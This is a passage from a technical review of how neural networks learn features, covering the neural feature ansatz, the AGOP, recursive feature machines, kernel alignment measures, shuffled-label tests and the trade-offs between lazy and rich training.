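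The same feature improves accuracy when the test images also contain the star. A network trained on images of 500 aeroplanes and only 53 trucks reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy while its test accuracy was still about 80 per cent. With more training, its matrices concentrated on the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.4 per cent.

### How gradient descent produces the agreement

The simplest proof by Radhakrishnan and colleagues concerns a network trained on a single example x, with first-layer weights that start at zero. Every gradient step adds a matrix of the form cxᵀ, where c is a vector with one entry per hidden unit. The weights therefore always have the form W = bxᵀ for some vector b, and WᵀW = |b|²xxᵀ. Any gradient of f with respect to the input is Wᵀ times another vector, so it points along x and its outer product is also proportional to xxᵀ. The argument doesn't depend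 on the label, so the ansatz holds even if the label is wrong.

Agreement can also arise without training. In a two-layer ReLU network whose readout weights are random and independent, with mean zero and variance 1, averaging ∇f∇fᵀ over the readout weights removes the products between different units and leaves the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over the active units. If each unit is active on half the inputs, averaging over the inputs as well gives ½WᵀW, whatever the first-layer weights are. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks with random later layers, under a common simplifying assumption about gradients.

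In a trained network the later layers are no longer random, so Beaglehole and colleagues asked why the agreement survives. If z = Wx is the list of inputs to the hidden units, the chain rule gives ∇ₓf = Wᵀ∇_z f, and so

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average outer product of the gradients ∇_z f. The two matrices would agree perfectly if K were the identity. In the example with five relevant inputs, K was far from the identity, but the cosine was still 0.93. When the team kept K's eigenvalues and replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the cosine fell to 0.53. The remaining agreement therefore came from W and K being aligned with each other.

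Gradient descent creates this alignment because it changes W most in the directions that affect the output. After a short time t, the change in the weights is approximately

ΔW ≈ t Σᵢ rᵢ ∇_z f(xᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

where rᵢ depends on the error on example i. Let X have the training inputs as its rows, let R be the diagonal matrix of the rᵢ, and let P contain the inner products of ∇_z f between all pairs of examples. Then, up to constants,

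ΔWᵀΔW ∝ XᵀRPRX and ΔWᵀKΔW ∝ XᵀRP²RX.

The two expressions differ only by one power of P, and P and P² have the same eigenvectors. For example, if the first expression has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the second has eigenvalues 9 and 1 along the same directions, and the cosine between the two expressions is 0.98.

Beaglehole and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, this cosine tends to 1 for infinitely wide two-layer networks if the inputs are high-dimensional and spread evenly over a sphere and the target has a linear part. They also constructed data for which the cosine is low. The labels enter both of the quantities being compared in the same way, through R, so the two can agree early in training even if the labels follow no rule.

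The initial weights can hide the effect. In fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the correlation based on ΔW was consistently higher than the one based on the full weights. In the five-input task, a network with large initial weights ended with a neural feature matrix close to the identity. When each update had a fixed length, with long steps in the first layer and short ones elsewhere, both matrices came to resemble the true function's AGOP much more closely, whatever the initial scale.

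### Kernel methods that learn features

The AGOP can be computed for any differentiable function, including one that contains no neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to give kernel methods a way to learn features. An ordinary kernel method fixes its measure of similarity in advance. Their recursive feature machine uses a kernel such as

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))),

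where γ > 0 is a constant and the matrix M determines how much each input direction counts towards the distance. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with M equal to the identity and fit the training data with the kernel.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and replace M with it, or with a power of it.
3. Fit the data again with the new kernel, and repeat.

If M becomes diagonal with entries 4 and 0, for example, differences in x₂ no longer count, and differences in x₁ count twice as much as before. On 121 tabular tasks, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel with M fixed and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. The comparison with the fixed kernel isolates the effect of feature learning, a gain of 1.6 percentage points.

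In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained recursive feature machines on sparse parities of 2, 3 and 4 out of 50 inputs, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples. M concentrated on the relevant inputs. The AGOP can detect these inputs even though no single input correlates with the label. If f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, with inputs of ±1, the slope along x₁ is x₂x₃, whose square is always 1. The cross terms average to zero, so the AGOP is 1 on the three relevant diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else.

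However, the labels do not determine the AGOP when the inputs take only the values ±1. The function (s³ − 7s)/6, with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, gives the same labels on every possible input, but all its gradients point along (1, 1, 1). Its AGOP therefore has equal entries throughout the 3 × 3 block, and its cosine with the first AGOP is only 0.58.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) showed that recursive feature machines also grok on addition modulo 61. The kernel fitted the training pairs exactly in every round, so the training loss was always zero. For the first eight rounds or so, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent.

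M was already changing during the flat stretch. It has one row and one column for each possible value of a and of b. In the final matrix, the block linking a to b was circulant, meaning each row was the previous row shifted by one place. The block's eigenvectors are waves of the kind networks learn on the same task.

Mallinar and colleagues tracked the change with two measures:

- **Circulant deviation** is the variation along the block's wrapped diagonals, divided by the sum of its squared entries. It is 0 for a circulant block and about 0.98 for a 61 × 61 block of independent random entries with mean zero.
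- **AGOP alignment** is the cosine between the current AGOP and the final one.

Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment both improved gradually from the first rounds. But neither could have forecast the jump, because circulant deviation requires knowing the solution's structure and AGOP alignment requires the trained model. AGOP alignment is measured against the final model, so it would reach 1 by the end even if that model had failed to generalise.

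The evidence that circulant structure helps generalisation comes from an experiment in which the team transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix before training. An ordinary kernel method, which does not learn features, then generalised better than the recursive feature machine. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the transformed pairs reached full test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the original inputs did not reach it in 3,000.

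Networks trained in the usual way developed similar blocks, and the correlation between their neural feature matrix and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking cannot depend on gradient descent or the size of network weights, because recursive feature machines grok without either.

### How the exponent depends on depth

The best exponent in the ansatz depends on the number of layers. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves this for linear networks with L layers, f(x) = W_L…W₂W₁x. The proof assumes that the layers are balanced, meaning WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for every pair of neighbouring layers. Gradient flow preserves this property if it holds at the start of training.

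A linear network has the same gradient everywhere. For L = 3, the AGOP is therefore

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₃ᵀW₃W₂W₁.

Balance allows two substitutions:

1. Replace W₃ᵀW₃ with W₂W₂ᵀ. The product becomes W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁.
2. Replace W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ. The product becomes W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³.

The same steps give AGOP = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L for any depth L, so W₁ᵀW₁ = (AGOP)^(1/L). If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to exp(−2λt), and the relation holds in the limit.

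When the layers are balanced, the relation holds exactly before the first training step and throughout training, and the proof doesn't use the labels. Perfect agreement in these networks therefore doesn't show whether they have learned the task.

In one experiment with five linear layers and unbalanced starting weights, the cosine was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. A high starting value is expected when both matrices are close to a multiple of the identity. Even two unrelated random layers of this size, with 64 units and 20 inputs, have neural feature matrices with a cosine of about 0.76. Interpreting a score of 0.9 therefore requires comparing it with the untrained network's score, or subtracting the initial weights as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did.

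In the extreme case of a single linear unit f(x) = a(w · x), the neural feature matrix is wwᵀ and the AGOP is a²wwᵀ, so their cosine is 1 whenever a and w are not zero. The score is therefore the same whether the unit is trained or untrained, and whether training is lazy or rich.

### A ReLU network that violates the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues also give a nonlinear network that computes its target exactly and does not satisfy the ansatz for any exponent. The target is

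f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊,

where [z]₊ is the ReLU, and the inputs are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. Two hidden units with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and readouts of 1 compute this function, and their neural feature matrix is the identity.

The slope along x₁ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and likewise for x₂. Each slope is 1 on half the inputs, and both are 1 on a quarter of them. The AGOP therefore has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). Raising the AGOP to the power α makes the ratio of its eigenvalues 3^α. The identity's eigenvalues have a ratio of 1, so no positive α makes the two matrices proportional.

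The cosine between the two matrices is nevertheless 0.89, and it rises to 0.97 with the square root of the AGOP. Researchers would usually count such scores as support for the ansatz. Smaller exponents bring the cosine as close to 1 as desired, because they push the AGOP towards the identity. Choosing the exponent after training can therefore make the agreement look better than it is.

Adding a third hidden unit with weight vector (1, 1) and a readout of 0 leaves the function unchanged. The neural feature matrix now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, which is exactly four times the AGOP, so the cosine rises from 0.89 to 1. Weight decay would eventually remove this unit, which suggests deriving a relation that accounts for weight decay.

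### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive such a relation from the condition that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective is zero. With weight decay, the objective is the mean loss on the training examples plus (λ/2)|W|², where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights. Let hᵢ be the layer's input on example i, let zᵢ = Whᵢ be its output, and let ℓᵢ be the loss on that example. The derivation takes three steps:

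1. At a stationary point, λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∇_z ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ = 0.
2. Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. This gives λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ (Wᵀ∇_z ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ = 0.
3. By the chain rule, Wᵀ∇_z ℓᵢ is ∇_h ℓᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input.

Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇_h ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

A simple example is the network f(x) = awx, trained on a single input of mean square 1 with label x, half the squared error as the loss and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training ends with a² = w² = 0.9, so the network outputs 0.9x, unless the weights collapse to zero, which is also a stationary point. At the nonzero solution, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is (0.9x − x) × 0.9 = −0.09x. Multiplying this by −x/λ and averaging gives 0.9, which equals w². The formula depends on the small error that weight decay leaves, because the gradient would be zero without it.

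The theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and, unlike the ansatz, has no exponent to choose. *FACT*, a later version of the paper by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, compares their predictions in fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the first layer's WᵀW after training.

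| Training images | Weight decay | Theorem | Square root of AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.830 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.896 | 0.722 |

The theorem's correlations are below 1 because training stopped near a stationary point, not exactly at one. Neither column can replace accuracy on a test set as a measure of generalisation. The AGOP's correlation is almost the same with 1,000 training digits as with 60,000, although 60 times as much data normally makes a network much more accurate on new digits.

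The theorem's formula is also a poor measure of progress during training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation used to test it was low for most of training, when there is no reason to expect the formula to hold, and rose sharply only near the end.

The theorem's matrix does work as an update rule. When it replaced the AGOP in a recursive feature machine, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.22 per cent, compared with 85.10 per cent for the AGOP version and 83.71 per cent for the kernel without feature learning. Both versions also learned sparse parity and grokked modular addition. For a large class of kernels, the two updates are sums over the same pairs of training examples, weighted by different measures of similarity. On modular addition the two measures were nearly proportional, which helps to explain why the ansatz so often holds.

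The two relations can also come apart completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network of squaring units on the target

y = τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with τ = 0.02.

All but one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest had four values drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. At the common input, the slopes are 0.02 along x₁ and x₂ and zero along x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP lies almost entirely in the first two inputs. But the weights have to be much larger for x₃x₄, because its coefficient is 50 times that of x₁x₂. After training, the theorem's matrix had a cosine of 0.994 with WᵀW, while the AGOP's was below 0.068. The team proved that, for any exponent, suitable settings make the AGOP's cosine as small as desired while the network closely fits the true function, so low agreement doesn't prove that a network generalises poorly.

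A network can also have high agreement and generalise badly. The theorem holds at every stationary point, including one where the network has memorised its training set. A single linear unit trained with slight weight decay on the coin-toss labels from the earlier example ends up satisfying the theorem exactly. The cosine between its WᵀW and its AGOP is 1, but it does worse on new data than always outputting zero.

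### Comparing the learned function with the true one

Both relations compare two properties of the same network. In an artificial task, where the true function f\* is known, researchers can instead compare the network's AGOP with that of f\*. Tansley and colleagues proved that even this agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good fit.

A network f can have the same average gradient outer product (AGOP) as the target function f\* and still predict badly, because adding a constant does not change a gradient. If f = f\* + 100, the two AGOPs are identical, but every prediction is wrong by 100. Correcting the constant would not always solve the problem, because the AGOP also ignores the sign of the gradient. For example, f = |x₁| has the same AGOP as f\* = x₁, but the two functions are uncorrelated if x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero.

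To show that agreement is not necessary, Tansley and colleagues add a small, fast oscillation to a simple function:

f\*(x) = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂,

where x₁ is uniform between −π and π. Suppose the network learns f(x) = x₂ and misses the oscillation. Its error is never more than 1/n. But the slope of f\* along x₁ is −n sin(n²x₁), which grows with n and has a mean square of n²/2. The AGOP of f\* has n²/2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the network's has 0 and 1.

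For n = 10, these diagonals are (50, 1) and (0, 1), and the cosine between the matrices is 1/√2501, or about 0.02. The network's mean absolute error is only 0.064.

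## How much the representation changes and whether the change is useful

The AGOP and the neural feature matrix describe a network at a single moment. Researchers can also detect feature learning by comparing a network's representations before and after training. The distance between the two is the representation change. Researchers can compute it without knowing any target directions, but it doesn't show whether the change helps on new data.

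### Comparing two kernels

Most such comparisons use kernels, because a rotation of a layer's activations leaves its kernel unchanged. For n inputs, a kernel gives an n × n matrix of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared two such matrices, K and L, by centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖ ‖L_c‖).

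Here ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The subscript c stands for centring, which subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adds back the overall mean. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two centred kernels, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Centring removes whatever all inputs have in common. Suppose one kernel is x₁x₁′ + 10 and the other is x₂x₂′ + 10, and the four inputs are the combinations of x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±1. The constant 10 dominates both kernel matrices, so their cosine similarity is 0.99 before centring. Centring reduces it to 0, which is the right value for kernels that depend on unrelated properties of the inputs.

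Replacing L with yyᵀ, where y is the list of labels, gives the kernel–label alignment. It is the centred version of the kernel–target alignment that Atanasov and colleagues used to detect silent alignment.

To illustrate both scores, take the same four inputs with the label x₁, and a kernel that starts as x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. Training changes the weights on the two terms, and CKA here is the cosine between the weights before and after training. If the weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), CKA is 3/√10, or about 0.95.

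| Final weights on x₁ and x₂ | Change from the start (1 − CKA) | Kernel–label alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

A kernel changes by the same amount whether it drops the irrelevant input or the relevant one, and only its alignment with the labels distinguishes the two cases.

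Rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change CKA, but other linear transformations can. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by all invertible linear transformations could not distinguish between layers with at least as many units as there are examples, if their activations are linearly independent across examples. But CKA's sensitivity to some of these transformations also means that directions with large activations dominate it, so a small but useful feature may hardly affect the score.

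### Distance from the initial kernel

The NTK stays almost fixed in lazy training, so the amount it changes became a natural measure of feature learning. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) used the relative change ‖K_final − K_initial‖/‖K_initial‖, computed on test inputs. This change depended on the network's output scale α and width h only through α√h. The measure also counts growth in the kernel's overall size, so if training only doubles the kernel, the relative change is 1 while 1 − CKA is 0.

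Early experiments suggested that the change in the NTK was useful. In the same paper, a kernel method that used the final NTK had essentially the same generalisation error as the trained network. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reported that the NTK changes rapidly at the start of standard training and outperforms the initial NTK by a factor of 3 within three or four epochs. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the two measures used in that work, a scale-invariant distance between kernels and a kernel velocity that tracks this distance between neighbouring moments in training.

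*A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) offers a reason for the improvement. In its simplified model, gradient descent changes the features in a way that makes the loss fall faster, and the kernel becomes aligned with the functions being learned. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that alignment with the labels also rose in BERT-small, a small language model, as it learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

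All these experiments measured usefulness separately, by error or by alignment. The distance between the initial and final representations can be large even when a network has learned nothing. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained a network on MNIST digits with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. After 200 epochs its accuracy was about 10 per cent, the chance level for ten digits, but the CKA between its initial and final last-layer kernels had fallen from 1 to 0.20.

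The distance can also rank networks wrongly. Nam and colleagues made training lazier by dividing the targets by a larger number α, which is similar to enlarging the network's output. All three networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

| α (larger is lazier) | CKA with the initial kernel | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.068 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 0.041 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 0.052 | 88.3% |

By this measure, the laziest network had changed slightly more than the richest. All three kernels had changed so much since initialisation that the remaining differences were not very informative.

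### The feature learning gap

To judge whether a change in features is useful, Göring and colleagues compare a network with the kernel method it would be if its features stayed fixed. Their feature learning gap for m training examples is

Δ(m) = (test error of the NTK method) − (test error of the network).

The NTK method fits the network's training labels using the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK), then measures the gap in generalisation between the network and the kernel. The gap is positive when the network generalises better.

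Their main artificial task is a merged-staircase function. Each input has 30 values of ±1, and the target is

z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇ + z₀z₄ + z₄z₅z₇ + z₁ + z₃z₇ + z₀z₁z₂z₃z₄z₆z₇.

In this order, every term contains exactly one input not in the earlier terms, so a network that has found the earlier inputs needs to find only one more at each step. A parity of seven inputs on its own has no such intermediate steps.

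On this function and on a multi-index function, networks and kernels performed similarly until the training set reached about 1,000 examples. Beyond that size, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower. Göring and colleagues define this critical size as the point after which a sufficiently wide network's error stays below roughly a tenth of the kernel's. The critical size did not depend on width once the network was wide enough, and depended only weakly on depth and learning rate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a convolutional network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

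The gap is a fair test of usefulness, but calculating it requires the test errors of both methods. A measure of representation change would be more valuable if it indicated the size of the gap without those errors.

### Training on shuffled labels

Göring and colleagues applied their shuffled-label test to three families of measures. The test compares a measure's scores after training on true labels with its scores after training on shuffled labels.

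**Change in the NTK.** The first score was 1 − CKA between the initial and final NTK. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it was similar for true and shuffled labels. On the staircase function, the score at first looked promising because it rose with true labels, but not with shuffled labels, at around 3,000 examples, near the point where the network began to outperform its kernel.

The team then divided the network's output by γ = 0.01, which makes it 100 times larger and training lazier. The difference between the two scores disappeared, while the generalisation error with true labels remained nearly the same. A network can therefore learn the staircase function without the NTK change that had seemed to mark its success. (One sentence in the paper also describes the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable at this setting, which is hard to reconcile with an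 unchanged error.)

**Number of last-layer features used.** The second score is how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel, taken in order of decreasing eigenvalue, are needed to account for 95 per cent of the network's output. Suppose the output is 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₃, where the eigenfunctions e₁ and e₃ have unit size. The squared coefficients are 0.64 and 0.36, so the first two eigenfunctions account for only 64 per cent of the output and the score is 3. Networks that concentrate their output on a few strong features have low scores.

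This score did not separate true from shuffled labels either, on CIFAR-10 or on the staircase function. It compares the features with the network's own output, and a network can compute wrong answers from a few strong features as easily as right ones.

**Feature dimensionality.** The third score comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. If a layer represents feature i by the weight vector Wᵢ, the feature's dimensionality is

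Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ divided by its length. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. Three equally long vectors at 120 degrees in a plane each have D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, because three features share two dimensions.

The paper's main text and a histogram caption conflict on the result for 20,000 staircase examples. According to the main text, true labels produced a clear pattern in the first layer, with most values near zero and a few larger ones for the important inputs, and shuffled labels did not. According to the caption, shuffled labels produced that pattern and true labels produced diffuse values, but the caption's conclusion is about the final layer. An appendix chart supports the main text on the first layer, where the share of zero values rises around the critical training set size. It does not rise in the later layers.

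First-layer feature dimensionality is therefore a partial exception to the failures, but its use is limited. We can check that the few large values belong to the right inputs only if we already know which inputs those are. Changing the output scale also shifts the whole distribution. A related score, which measures how much individual examples share dimensions, did not separate the two kinds of labels.

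Nam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Göring's, found the same problem with a score of their own. Their low-rank score is 1 − CKA between the last hidden layer's kernel and a kernel that gives equal weight to the functions the network outputs and none to anything else. The score is 0 when the layer contains only what the outputs need, which they take as a sign of rich training. The table gives results for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Every network in the table reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

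| Data and training | Low-rank score (lower is richer) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 0.031 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels shuffled | 0.042 | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels shuffled | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, learning rate 0.005 | 0.053 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, learning rate 0.05 | 0.025 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100, learning rate 0.2 | 0.039 | 74.5% |

Among the three CIFAR-100 networks, all trained on true labels, those with lower scores have higher accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the score is almost the same at 95 per cent accuracy as at chance level. A measure that fails the shuffled-label test can therefore still help to compare training methods on one reliable dataset, but it cannot show that a network has found a true rule.

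### Alignment with the true target

The table of final kernel weights suggests replacing the distance from the start with alignment to the labels. Alignment with the training labels doesn't pass the shuffled-label test either. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the label vector y lies along the strongest directions of a layer's activations:

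Alignment = Σ (uᵢ · y)², summed over directions whose singular value σᵢ is at least τ.

Here uᵢ lists the i-th direction's values on the examples, σᵢ is the strength of that direction, and τ is a chosen threshold. High alignment helps a linear readout learn quickly because the readout needs only small weights on strong directions.

Researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on shuffled labels for two MNIST digits. Before training, the labels were spread over many directions. Afterwards they lay mostly along the strongest few, even though no rule connected the images to the labels. When the network was trained on true labels, this alignment rose on test data as well as training data. The useful measure is therefore alignment with the true target on new inputs.

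For a fixed kernel, *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) defines the cumulative power C(k) as the share of the target's squared size that lies in the kernel's first k eigenfunctions. If one target has a larger C(k) than another at every k, the kernel needs fewer examples to learn the first target. In the earlier example of a kernel with eigenvalues 9 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the target x₁ has C(1) = 1 and the target x₂ has C(1) = 0. Kernel–label alignment reduces the C(k) curve to one number, so it doesn't show the order in which the kernel learns the parts of the target.

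Göring and colleagues found that cumulative power accounts for the differences in kernel error between their tasks. The initial NTK already suits CIFAR-10, where the network gains little over its kernel at moderate sample sizes. The staircase function is a poor match for the initial NTK, so learned features can improve the result much more.

They then applied the idea to trained networks by counting how many last-layer eigenfunctions are needed to express the true target, rather than the network's own output. As the training set grew, this count closely followed the generalisation error. The score that failed the shuffled-label test differed only in using the network's output for comparison.

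Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because once a network predicts perfectly, its output matches the target and the two counts must be equal. The result is still useful because it shows that the failure came from what the measure compared the features with. But computing the improved score requires the true target, or at least correct labels for new inputs, and anyone with those labels can measure the test error directly.

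### An intermediate richness setting can work best

The scores described so far measure what happened in a network, whereas the richness setting is the output scale or initialisation scale that an experimenter chooses before training. The two are easy to confuse because Göring and colleagues use "feature learning strength" for measured change, while other papers use it for the setting. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that scaling down the output makes training richer and scaling it up makes training lazier, even in networks of ordinary width.

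In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) tested how this choice affects generalisation. They multiplied a network's output by c and divided the learning rate by c, so a smaller c means a richer setting. For each of four convolutional networks, they tried many combinations of c and learning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They ran each combination three times, averaged the results, and kept only the combinations in which every run exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy.

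Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate c in all four networks. In one, the best result was 59.76 per cent at c = 1/16, compared with 53.57 per cent at the default c = 1. Making training richer than the optimum lowered accuracy. Tuning only the learning rate would have missed the improvement, because 53.57 per cent was the best result at c = 1 over all the learning rates tried.

Longer training did not explain the decline at very rich settings. The networks had already passed their best test accuracy, and further training made them worse. On a set of artificial dog pictures, using a separate validation set to choose when to stop training did not change the best c. The team made these pictures more varied by letting more of the generator's random inputs vary. The more varied the pictures, the more accuracy a network lost by using the wrong c.

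The size of the gain may depend on the training method. Yeom and colleagues left out data augmentation, weight decay, momentum and learning-rate schedules to reach near-perfect training accuracy. Nam and colleagues' best ResNet18 reached 78.3 per cent on the same dataset under different training conditions. It is not known whether tuning c would add six points to a network that already performs that well.

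### Over-alignment with the sample mean

Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a theory of two-layer ReLU networks that classify two Gaussian clouds. Each input is

x = κys + σz,

where y is the label ±1, s is a signal direction of length 1, z is random noise, and κ and σ set the strength of the signal and the noise. The best linear classifier uses the direction s. The network doesn't know s and sees only a finite sample.

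The initialisation scale α controls richness here. In a ReLU network with L layers and no offsets, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L, so a small α acts like a small c. With small α, training has two phases:

1. While the weights are small, the hidden units that respond to one class turn towards the mean of that class's training examples. The loss hardly changes, as in the early alignment of linear networks. The smaller α is, the longer this phase lasts and the closer the units get to the mean. The remaining angle shrinks roughly as √α.
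2. The weights grow and the loss falls, but their directions stay nearly the same.

A sample mean differs from the true signal. If the class has n₊ examples in d dimensions, the noise in its mean has length about σ√(d/n₊), so the angle φ between the mean and s satisfies tan φ ≈ σ√(d/n₊)/κ. With κ = 1.5, σ = 1 and d = 128, the angle is about 56 degrees for 25 examples and 9 degrees for 2,500.

The theory divides the network's excess error into two parts. The directions at least as close to the sample mean as the network's direction form a cone around the mean. **Over-alignment** is the error of the best direction in the cone minus the lowest possible error. **Over-fitting** is the network's error minus the error of the best direction in the cone.

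For example, let κ = σ = 1 and let the sample mean lie 40 degrees from s. A classifier at an angle θ from s has error Φ(−cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lowest possible error, at θ = 0, is Φ(−1), or 15.9 per cent.

| Network's angle from the sample mean | Its possible angles from the signal | Its possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (richest) | 40° | 22.2% |
| 10° | 30° to 50° | 19.3% to 26.0% |
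| 40° (laziest) | 0° to 80° | 15.9% to 43.1% |

At an angle of 0 degrees, the network copies the sample mean, including its noise, and all its excess error is over-alignment. At 40 degrees, the cone contains s, so over-alignment is zero, but the network may end up far from s on the other side of the mean. An intermediate angle limits both kinds of error.

Yeom and colleagues proved an upper bound on the excess error in which the over-alignment term falls and the over-fitting term rises as the scale α grows. This trade-off in the bound doesn't prove that the true error is lowest at an intermediate α, but the excess error was lowest there in their simulations with 50 examples, 128 dimensions and 64 hidden units.

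The proof also assumes that any two training examples point in broadly similar directions if they belong to the same class, and in broadly opposite directions if they don't. Photographs don't generally meet this condition, so the theory's mechanism may explain the CIFAR-100 results, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

The analysis does predict how the optimum should move. As the number of examples grows relative to the number of dimensions, the sample mean approaches s and the best α approaches zero, so the usual advice that richer training is better becomes correct. Differentiating the error bound suggests that the best c is proportional to 1/(n²h), where n is the number of examples and h is the width, so doubling the training set would divide the best c by four. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on the artificial dog pictures, the best c followed this prediction closely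 when the team varied n and h separately.

### Tasks that favour lazy or rich training

The best setting also depends on the target function. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compared the two extremes for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input. On three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, lazy training gave lower test errors. The feature learning gap is negative if it is computed with the kernel from this lazy training.

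Their explanation is that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained on n examples in the rich regime, its hidden units' weights end up pointing in at most about n distinct directions. The network's function is then a sum of a limited number of ReLU pieces, each with a sharp bend. Lazy training keeps the weights spread over all directions, which gives a smoother function.

To find out when smoothness matters, the team studied random target functions on a sphere in d dimensions. The generalisation error falls as n^(−β), and a larger β means faster learning. For a sufficiently smooth target, their calculation gives

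β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for lazy training with the NTK, and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for rich training.

| Dimension d | β, lazy | β, rich |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In five dimensions, training on ten times as many examples divides the error by about 316 under lazy training and by about 56 under rich training. If the target is rough enough, its roughness limits both methods, and their errors fall at the same rate as examples are added. The derivation isn't fully rigorous in more than two dimensions, but experiments with a constant target in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions agreed with it.

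Images have a similar smoothness, because slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues measured a network's relative sensitivity, which is the average squared change in its output under small deformations divided by the average squared change under random noise of the same size. The deformations moved each pixel by about one position. Lazy networks were less sensitive than feature-learning networks on all three datasets. This supports the explanation, although the researchers did not vary sensitivity alone to test whether it affects the error.

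The result doesn't hold for modern convolutional networks, where feature learning makes the output more stable under deformations and usually improves accuracy. Petrini and colleagues say the reason is still unexplained.

Rich training helps with the staircase and multi-index functions for the opposite reason. These targets depend on only a few of the many inputs or directions, so a network benefits from concentrating its weights on those few. Petrini and colleagues saw a similar benefit on images, where rich networks learned to ignore pixels near the edges, but for fully connected networks the harm from a less smooth function was larger than this benefit.

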